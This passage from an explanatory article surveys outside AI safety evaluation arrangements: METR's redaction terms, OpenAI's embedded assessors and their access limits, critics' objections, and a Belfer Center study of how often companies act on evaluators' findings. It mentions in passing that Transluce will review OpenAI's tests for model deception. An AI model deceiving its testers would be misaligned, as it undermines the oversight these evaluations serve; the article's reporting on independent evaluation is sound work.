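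METR's terms are much stronger, because it can tell readers that it disagrees with a redaction. But they don't guarantee that readers see the evidence, and METR's November report on Anthropic was heavily redacted. A right to challenge redactions also doesn't cover evidence that a company never included in its own report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found no redactions to comment on in that section of Anthropic's February risk report, which still relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

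### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. OpenAI said the work supported its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Transluce, a nonprofit, published its terms three days earlier in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It says it has editorial control of its report, takes no payment from OpenAI and will spend six weeks there from early December, reviewing the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce can't publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

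That last restriction covers good and bad results alike, but it could still bias what the public sees. A developer may keep a model internal because it did badly in tests, and an average over the released models would then understate how often the developer's models misbehave.

Transluce's access terms are unusually informative. It can request more access as it works, and it will report what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. Like a register, a list of refused requests shows readers where evidence is missing, but it covers only what the evaluator thought to request.

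Apollo plans to place six people at OpenAI for four months. Zvi quotes the terms of the arrangement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Redactions would still bias the published results if unfavourable findings tended to contain the most confidential detail. Apollo can publish something it learned from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a point, Apollo may say so.

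Many researchers said these arrangements fell well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

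Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI set different terms for each assessor and had the final say on much of what they would examine. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, as the article discloses. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, said he had watched outside assessors negotiate for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why the assessors needed to do so, given Altman's promise.

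OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Zvi thinks the four projects are a worthwhile first step, but notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

OpenAI's terms give evaluators considerable freedom to publish within a narrow scope. This protects findings evaluators have already made, but much of the selection can happen earlier, when the company decides which models, documents and people they can access.

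### After publication

An evaluator's freedom to publish also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on the findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November, collected 1,120 findings from 449 outside evaluation reports released between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the findings, 179 met its criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), it found no public record of a specific and proportionate response by the company, such as a new safeguard that the company attributed to the finding.

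The companies may have fixed some of these problems without saying so, or without crediting the evaluator. The 86% therefore measures public documentation, and the share of findings that companies ignored could be much lower. The Belfer Center recommends formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and for verifying the fixes, which would also create a record of which findings companies had addressed.
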